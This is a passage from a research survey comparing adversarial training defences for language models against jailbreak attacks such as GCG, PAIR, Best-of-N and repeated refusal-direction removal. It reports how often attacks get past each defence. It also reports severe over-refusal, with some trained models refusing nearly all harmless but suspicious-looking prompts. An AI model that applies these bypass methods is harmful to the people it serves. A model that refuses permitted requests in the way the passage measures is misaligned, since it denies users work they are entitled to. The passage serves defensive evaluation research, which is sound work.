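where $a_{t,j}^{(l)}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$. The outer sum covers a small set of clean examples. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05, while one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.5. The second is less active but has more influence on the loss.

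He and colleagues remove the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores and find a latent perturbation with PGD on the smaller copy. They then apply the perturbation to the full model and train on the result. The weights of the full model stay fixed. Training adjusts only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ are 64 perpendicular directions, and $Rh$ gives the components of $h$ along them. The formula replaces those components with new values, $Wh+b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. For example, if the only direction is $(1,\,0)$ and the new value is 1, the activation $(3,\,5)$ becomes $(1,\,5)$.

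The experiments use language models as text classifiers, so clean accuracy has its usual meaning. The table shows results for IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings, and R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes. The random attack tries suffixes of random tokens.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | GCG success | Random success | Computation per step ($10^{12}$ operations) |
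|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No defence | 98% | 97% | 93% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 8% | 3,750.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAT | 98% | 8% | 1% | 184.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAT | 95% | 2% | 0% | 167.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pruned attack, small correction | 98% | 15% | 5% | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | No defence | 100% | 99% | 98% | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | R2D2 | 96% | 35% | 7% | 331.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | CAT | 97% | 35% | 3% | 75.9 |
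| Qwen2.5 3B | LAT | 95% | 10% | 6% | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Pruned attack, small correction | 98% | 26% | 38% | 39.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | No defence | 97% | 97% | 73% | – |
| Pythia 1.4B | R2D2 | 100% | 19% | 5% | 161.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | CAT | 98% | 19% | 4% | 32.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | LAT | 96% | 14% | 1% | 28.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Pruned attack, small correction | 94% | 33% | 14% | 19.6 |

On average, the new method used 29.6% less computation per step than LAT and trained only 0.0118% as many parameters as the model has. GCG's success rate was 13 to 19 points higher than with LAT, which He and colleagues call a moderate loss of robustness. Clean accuracy was three points higher than with LAT on two models and two points lower on Pythia. These differences may be noise, because the comparison seems to have used far fewer texts than the validation set of more than 22,000 reviews. The undefended Pythia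 scored 97% in the comparison but 94.4% on the validation set.

The choice of neurons strongly affected robustness. With 25% of the neurons removed by score, GCG succeeded against the trained Pythia model in 33% of cases, compared with 26% when the attack used the unpruned model. Removing the same number at random raised the success rate to 95%, about the same as with no defence. Removing half the neurons by score raised it to 89%. On EnronSpam, a collection of emails, pruning 25% of the neurons lowered GCG's success rate from 26% to 8% and left clean accuracy unchanged at 99%.

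Few studies compare component-based methods with adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacked inputs. Park and colleagues compared ASGuard with fine-tuning on a fixed set of past-tense jailbreaks, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested only a single-step embedding attack and training on stored examples. He and colleagues did compare their method with R2D2, which keeps searching, but neither was consistently better. Their method resisted GCG better than R2D2 on IMDB with Llama and Qwen, but worse with Pythia. In a password-checking task with very short inputs, GCG succeeded in 52% of cases against their method, 88% against LAT and 4% against R2D2, all with 100% clean accuracy. R2D2 training on IMDB was limited, and more might improve its results.

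All these figures depend on a fairly short GCG attack of only ten rounds. Against the new method on Qwen, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time and GCG 26%. A gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one is a possible sign of gradient masking. He and colleagues suggest another explanation, that random suffixes exploit a bias towards one class. They acknowledge that it would be useful to also test attacks designed for their defence.

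### Is robustness localised?

All these methods assume that a few components have an outsized effect on robustness, and there is good evidence that a few components can cause failures. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that jailbreaks suppress certain heads in early layers while safety-related heads in the middle layers stay active. Suppressing just eight early heads made models answer over 95% of requests they normally refused. But protecting those eight heads may not make a model robust, because an attack may succeed in other ways.

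Ordinary scores can also fail to identify the heads that matter under attack. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with two attention heads that performs perfectly on a task about repeated tokens. Ablation gives the heads equal scores, and the gradient-based choice would be to remove the less sensitive one. Yet under small perturbations, only that head's attention shifts to follow the repeated token, and removing it, but not the other head, lowers accuracy under attack.

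To detect such cases, Zhang and colleagues calculate bounds on a head's attention for every perturbation within a budget. They use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3. The head therefore always attends most to the first token.

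They applied the method to two heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had assigned the same role, attending to repeated names. For very small perturbations, they could certify that one head kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence. A missing certificate does not prove that the head would fail, and these perturbations are far smaller than replacing a word. Still, two heads with the same role on clean text may differ considerably in how reliably they perform it.

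Adversarial training may itself change how localised a behaviour is. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on ordinary text, with and without PGD attacks on the embeddings. The main test was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For each model, Elimadi searched for the smallest circuit that reproduced a given share of the behaviour, measured as

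$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}.$$

$Y$ is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The circuit keeps the $k$ connections with the highest EAP-IG scores, and all the others take their values from a sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the first circuit size tested that reached each level.

| Share of behaviour reproduced | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
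|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needed about half of its connections to reproduce 95% of the behaviour, while the adversarially trained model needed about 6%. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other attack strengths and with a second set of training texts. But the circuit is for choosing a name, so its small size does not mean that robustness itself depends on few components. Both models chose the right name in more than 99% of cases, but on a second task, identifying years later than a given year, the clean score fell from 0.671 to 0.442 after adversarial training.

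One proposed reason for such changes is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. Suppose a network reads a feature from a direction that has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 1,000 other feature directions. An attacker who activates each of the other features by 0.02 can shift the reading by $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1$. The small changes add up, as in the dot-product argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

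Elimadi cites several recent studies that link superposition to adversarial vulnerability, including Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026). An earlier study by Elimadi found that superposition drops under adversarial training, attributed this to robust models representing fewer features, and found that the missing features were mostly fragile. In the GPT-2 experiment, a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few learned features, found 1,196 active features for the name task in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. Dropping fragile but useful features would also help explain the loss of clean accuracy, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. However, Bereska and colleagues found in 2025 that adversarial training can also increase the number of features.

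Under superposition, the components behind one behaviour would also carry unrelated features, so it would be difficult to suppress them without affecting other behaviours. This may be why scaling nine attention heads in Gemma, before any fine-tuning of its weights, lowered its MMLU score from 72.2% to 50.3%.

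## Whether the gains carry over to new prompts, models and tasks

Most published figures for internal training come from the people who proposed the method. They chose the starting model, the retain data, when to stop training, the attacks and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two methods, so comparing figures from separate papers doesn't show which method is better. Studies that test several methods under one protocol are more informative, although their authors usually have their own method to promote.

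### One model under three protocols

Three groups have tested both the original Llama 3 8B and a publicly released version trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), and all three apparently used the same release. The groups are Yu and colleagues, who developed refusal feature training (ReFAT); Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*; and Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. In the table, "XSTest" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered, and the other columns show attack success rates.

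| Evaluators | XSTest: original | XSTest: LAT | GCG: original | GCG: LAT | PAIR: original | PAIR: LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 97.2% | 98.0% | 27.1% | 9.1% | 29.9% | 20.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 66.0% | 44.4% | 39% | 9% | 30% | 15% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 94.8% | 20.8% | 27.7% | 8.0% | 55.1% | 34.6% |

The groups agree that LAT protects Llama 3 against GCG, but they disagree about how it affects the model's handling of harmless requests. Yu and colleagues report no decline, while Muhamed and colleagues report that the model refuses about four of every five harmless prompts. If all three groups tested the same weights, their results must differ because of how they tested them.

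Attack settings matter as much. Harmful requests made without a jailbreak succeeded against the original Llama 3 in 3.8% of cases for Muhamed and colleagues and 33% for Hu and colleagues. Muhamed and colleagues took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per request and counted a success if any was harmful. With 1,000 attempts, a request that has only a 0.04% chance of producing a harmful answer each time succeeds about 33% of the time.

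### What XSTest measures and MMLU misses

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" It also includes 200 harmful counterparts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone. XSTest compliance is the share of the 250 harmless questions that a model answers.

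In the original study, people sorted the responses into three groups. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even an inaccurate one. A full refusal gives no answer, or only suggests doing something else. A partial refusal partly refuses and partly answers, for instance by objecting to the phrase "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time there.

The same model's score can change a lot depending on how evaluators treat partial refusals and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B fully complied with 40.4% of the harmless questions when given its original system prompt and 70.4% when given none. Counting partial refusals as answers raises these figures to 62% and 86%.

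MMLU does not detect this kind of damage, since its questions are rarely sensitive and evaluators usually run it without the chat template. When Muhamed and colleagues applied LAT to Qwen3 8B, its MMLU score went from 76.6% to 76.7%, while its XSTest compliance fell from 94.8% to zero. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports the same problem with two defences that don't use internal training. They refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 points.

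XSTest doesn't measure the quality of answers, because an attempt counts as an answer even if it is useless. After ReFAT, GLM-4 9B still answered 95.6% of the harmless prompts, but its MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 7.78 to 2.84 out of 10.

### Retests on six model families

Muhamed and colleagues compared four trained defences with their own method, which edits a few neurons so that an attacker who tries to compute the refusal direction finds a decoy instead. Their main attack computes the refusal direction separately for every layer and removes it. Each cell in the table gives XSTest compliance, then the success rate of this attack.

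| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.8% / 85.1% | 95.6% / 1.1% | 98.4% / 4.8% | 20.8% / 6.8% | 60.4% / 4.4% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 98.0% / 84.9% | 93.6% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.8% / 90.7% | 98.0% / 77.6% | 96.8% / 24.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 97.2% / 8.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% / 66.5% | 79.2% / 65.0% | 86.4% / 5.5% | 51.2% / 0.0% | 77.6% / 7.4% |
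| Mistral 7B | 94.0% / 86.3% | 96.0% / 35.2% | 94.0% / 81.0% | 63.6% / 4.2% | 96.0% / 57.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 96.8% / 87.0% | 96.0% / 6.5% | 98.4% / 13.3% | 84.4% / 59.2% | 95.6% / 52.9% |

None of the four methods worked well on every model. Circuit breakers almost stopped the attack on Llama 3 and made hardly any difference on Gemma. RepBend did well on Gemma and poorly on Mistral. LAT resisted the attack on five of the six models, but XSTest compliance fell on all six, by 12 to 98 points.

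Some of these failures may come from poor settings. For the five models other than Llama 3, Muhamed and colleagues tried three to five settings for each trained defence, but 30 for their own method. LAT does seem hard to tune, though. *MixAT* also reports difficulty tuning it, because more robustness meant noticeably lower XSTest compliance and lower scores on multiple-choice science questions.

After training with circuit breakers, Yi answered 50.3% of direct harmful requests, up from 27.0%, yet the attack that removes the refusal direction never succeeded. The attack probably failed because removing the direction made Yi write unusable text, since a model that answers half of such requests when nobody attacks it has not learned to refuse them.

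Muhamed and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts on Llama 3. Circuit breakers lowered GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 3.8% and RepBend lowered it to 0.6%, so the original claims for these two methods hold up against this attack. The rate with ReFAT was 30.6%, slightly higher than with no defence, although Yu and colleagues had found that ReFAT roughly halved it. PAIR, which rewords the request, still succeeded in 30% to 39% of cases against all four methods and remained the most successful kind of prompt.

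An attacker can also repeat the removal, each time computing a new refusal direction from the changed activations and taking out the part of it that is orthogonal to the directions already removed. Within eight rounds, the success rate on Llama 3 reached 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breakers, which had held the simpler attack to 1.1%. The figure for ReFAT partly reflects broken output, since the model's MT-Bench score after eight rounds was only 4.0.

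Retests can also be wrong. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), circuit breakers reduced Llama 3's safe answers to 100 GCG prompts from 84% to 65%, whereas Muhamed and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found a large improvement against GCG. *From Detection to Refusal* also wrongly expands LAT as "Linear Adversarial Training" and wrongly describes circuit breakers as mapping inputs to a refusal direction, so its comparison deserves little weight.

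### Distributional adversarial training

A model may refuse every request in its training set, even under strong perturbations, and still answer one of those requests when it is put in the past tense or translated into another language. Hu and colleagues divide such failures into two kinds of error. *Optimisation error* arises when the inner attack fails to find the worst perturbation of a training prompt. *Approximation error* arises when the training prompts cover too little of the range of prompts that lead to harmful answers. They argue that earlier methods address optimisation error but neglect approximation error.

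Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), works backwards from harmful answers to prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, whereas an ordinary language model only continues a text. Training goes as follows:

1. Take the start of a harmful answer for each of 100 requests, and let the diffusion model LLaDA 8B write 1,000 prompts that could have come before it.
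2. Try these prompts on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 per request that produce the most harmful answers.
3. Run continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs token embeddings, on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(c\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}},$$

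where $\hat y$ is a harmful answer, $c$ a refusal and $x$ a generated prompt. $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model's output on ordinary requests close to the original's.

Hu and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss on generated prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$. $M$ is the largest size the loss can have, and $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a given answer, not a perturbation budget. This distance ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two losses can differ by at most 1. The guarantee is of limited use in practice because $\varepsilon$ depends on the true distribution of prompts, which is unknown. The theorem also does not cover the step of keeping only the 16 most effective prompts in 1,000, which changes the distribution.

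The main comparison uses 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Best-of-N makes 1,000 copies of a request, scrambling letters and capitalizing at random in each copy. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. The attack columns show success rates.

| Model | Training | XSTest answered | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
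| Llama 3 8B | Original | 66.0% | 63.8% | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 46.4% | 63.7% | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 44.4% | 61.9% | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 67.2% | 63.6% | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT with GCG samples | 45.6% | 61.2% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | Generated prompts only | 53.6% | 64.4% | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
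| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 74.8% | 78.9% | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 54.4% | 78.7% | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT with GCG samples | 38.8% | 77.8% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 46.4% | 77.3% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% |

DAT has by far the lowest figures in the last column, but almost all of its advantage comes from inpainting. On Llama 3, it did no better than CAT against GCG and worse than MixAT against PAIR. Inpainting also most resembles DAT's training data, since in both cases a diffusion model writes prompts for a given harmful answer. The comparison includes no translated or past-tense requests, although failures on these motivated DAT.

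Hu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and the number of attack steps, then plotted resistance to inpainting against XSTest compliance. At similar levels of compliance, DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT. Even when DAT answered nearly as many harmless prompts as the original Llama 3, it was about as robust as the earlier methods. These curves are better evidence than a single pair of scores, but they cover only inpainting, the attack that favours DAT. For Qwen2.5, DAT's compliance rate on harmless prompts in the table was eight points lower than CAT's.

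Two further experiments support the idea that coverage matters. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time after training on one generated prompt per request and 22% after training on 16, with XSTest compliance steady at around 40%. When Hu and colleagues instead used the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the success rate was 61% at equal compliance, so the quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. The embedding attack was also necessary, because Best-of-N still succeeded in 88% of cases against the model trained on generated prompts alone.

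Hu and colleagues trained the CAT baseline themselves and used released versions of LAT, circuit breakers and MixAT. They removed CAT's loss cut-offs and limited its attack by the number of steps instead of a radius, so their baseline differs from the original CAT. They say they tuned all settings on CAT and transferred them to DAT, which would favour CAT. But the published settings for the two methods differ. On Qwen2.5, for example, they trained DAT with 40 attack steps and CAT with 20.

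### Latent Personality Alignment

In *Latent Personality Alignment* (May 2026), Le, Williams-King and colleagues kept the latent attack but changed the training data. They trained chatbots on 66 statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions a harmful request. The model learns to answer "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement", while PGD perturbs its activations to make it agree. They hope that a model with a stable, considerate character will also refuse harmful requests.

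Le and colleagues say that LAT needs more than 150,000 examples, over 1,000 times as many as their method (LPA). About 150,000 of these are ordinary conversations, and only 4,500 are harmful requests. The total is the size of earlier training sets, and nobody has established it as a minimum by trying smaller ones. In July, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, compared only the harmful examples with LPA's statements, 4,947 against 66, a factor of 75. This comparison is fairer if harmful examples are the hard part to collect. LPA also needs no retain data, which is a separate advantage.

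The May paper also claims that LAT can badly reduce utility. On Llama 2, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.32 to 1.89 out of 10 after LAT, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured MT-Bench scores of 6.33 for the original Llama 2 and 5.86 for their own LAT version. Because the scores for the original model nearly match, the tests seem comparable, and the LAT model in the May paper was probably much worse. Its results show that LAT can go wrong, but they aren't evidence that it usually reduces utility this much.

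LPA kept its clean performance on Llama 2 because it changed the model very little. GCG still succeeded in 34% of cases, compared with 40% before training. A more strongly trained version lowered this to 16%. LPA did better on Llama 3, where GCG never succeeded and PAIR succeeded in 3% of cases, about the same as with LAT, while GSM8K accuracy was 73.7% with LPA and 45.8% with LAT. Le and colleagues put LPA's worst loss of utility at 0.9%, but in their table its MT-Bench score on Llama 3 falls from 7.94 to 7.34.

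Over-refusal was severe for both methods. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, chosen because many chatbots refuse them. Llama 3 refused 99.6% of them after LAT and 97.3% after LPA. A model that answers fewer than 3% of these prompts is not well calibrated, though Le and colleagues describe LPA as better calibrated.

Merzouk and colleagues moved the main experiments to Qwen3 8B and trained only on statements the model should reject. They stopped both LPA and LAT when the model began to lose utility, which for LPA was after 30 steps. As they acknowledge, LAT's attack success rates are therefore higher than in the original work. LPA reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests to nearly zero, while LAT needed 100 steps to reduce it to about 5%.

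Stopping both methods by the same criterion is reasonable, and the results cover eight training runs. LAT also trained on requests from HarmBench, which supplied the test requests, so in that respect the comparison favours LAT. But Merzouk and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which hardly measure refusals. At the chosen stopping point, LAT refused 99% of the sensitive but harmless questions in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 66% for LPA and 53% for the original model. LAT had therefore lost nearly all its usefulness on such questions before the stopping rule took effect. Merzouk and colleagues also tuned LPA's settings on this model. A fair test would tune LAT as thoroughly and stop both methods by a measure that includes over-refusal.

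The comparison is between two data sets for latent training, not between LAT and an alternative to it. Larger latent perturbations lowered LPA's attack success rates, though budgets above 1 added little, so the latent attack seems to contribute. The role of the statements is less certain. Training on reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements also eventually made successful attacks on Qwen3 rare, but at a 5% success rate it left much lower scores on a short version of MMLU.

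Merzouk and colleagues then applied LPA to Mistral 7B without changing the settings. After eight steps, GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3% and PAIR's from 73% to 25%. Accuracy stayed at 61% on MMLU but fell from 68% to 59% on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. They did not report over-refusal for this model.

### Larger models, reasoning models and deployment

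These comparisons test trained defences on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. *MixAT* reports very low attack success rates for a 32-billion-weight model, but that result comes from the method's developers. Some researchers now also use rerouting and LAT as baselines in work on making open-weight models resistant to retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does so, citing a 2025 benchmark by Che and colleagues in which circuit breakers were the best available method for this.

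Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an attacker more text to influence. A search of preprints found no replication of LAT on such models, though one search is weak evidence that none exists. The closest result is from *AdvChain* (2025), which trains reasoning models on adversarial chains of thought, so it uses text rather than perturbed activations. It reports less over-refusal than conventional safety training and small changes in mathematics and coding scores, such as one model's move from 51.3% to 49.3% on a hard mathematics competition.

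The comparisons also measure only written answers. An agent that uses tools could do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, and refusal rates for single requests are a poor measure of that risk. These studies don't provide evidence on whether any company has deployed a model trained with internal adversarial training.

### Controls for a convincing comparison

To isolate the effect of an internal perturbation, a comparison should start every method from the same model and use the same harmful requests and retain data. It also needs two controls, one trained on these data without a perturbation and one trained with random noise of the same size. Otherwise, a gain from new data can be mistaken for a gain from a better attack. For example, training on DAT's generated prompts sharply lowered the success rate of inpainting even without perturbing the embeddings. Every method should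 also get the same amount of computation, including computation used to search for good settings.

Researchers should choose layers, budgets and stopping points using requests and attacks that they leave out of the final test. This matters most for LAT, whose results depend heavily on the layer and the budget.

Small test sets and single training runs make many differences unreliable. With 100 requests, a measured success rate of 8% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The gap between 4% for CAT and 8% for DAT against GCG on Llama 3 could therefore easily be due to chance. A larger test set reduces this error, but only repeated training with different random seeds shows how much the trained models vary.

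Each defence also needs to be tested with attacks designed against it, with equal effort for every method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends persistent attacks fixed in advance, alongside utility checks. If the number of attempts is fixed beforehand, evaluators can't stop as soon as a favoured method looks good, but the attacker can still adapt to each model.

To assess clean performance, evaluators need to measure at least the quality of answers to ordinary requests in chat format and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers. The suspicious-looking requests must stay out of the training data, whereas Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on XSTest prompts. Evaluators can then compare attack success at equal clean performance, for example by tuning every method until the model answers 90% of the suspicious-looking requests.
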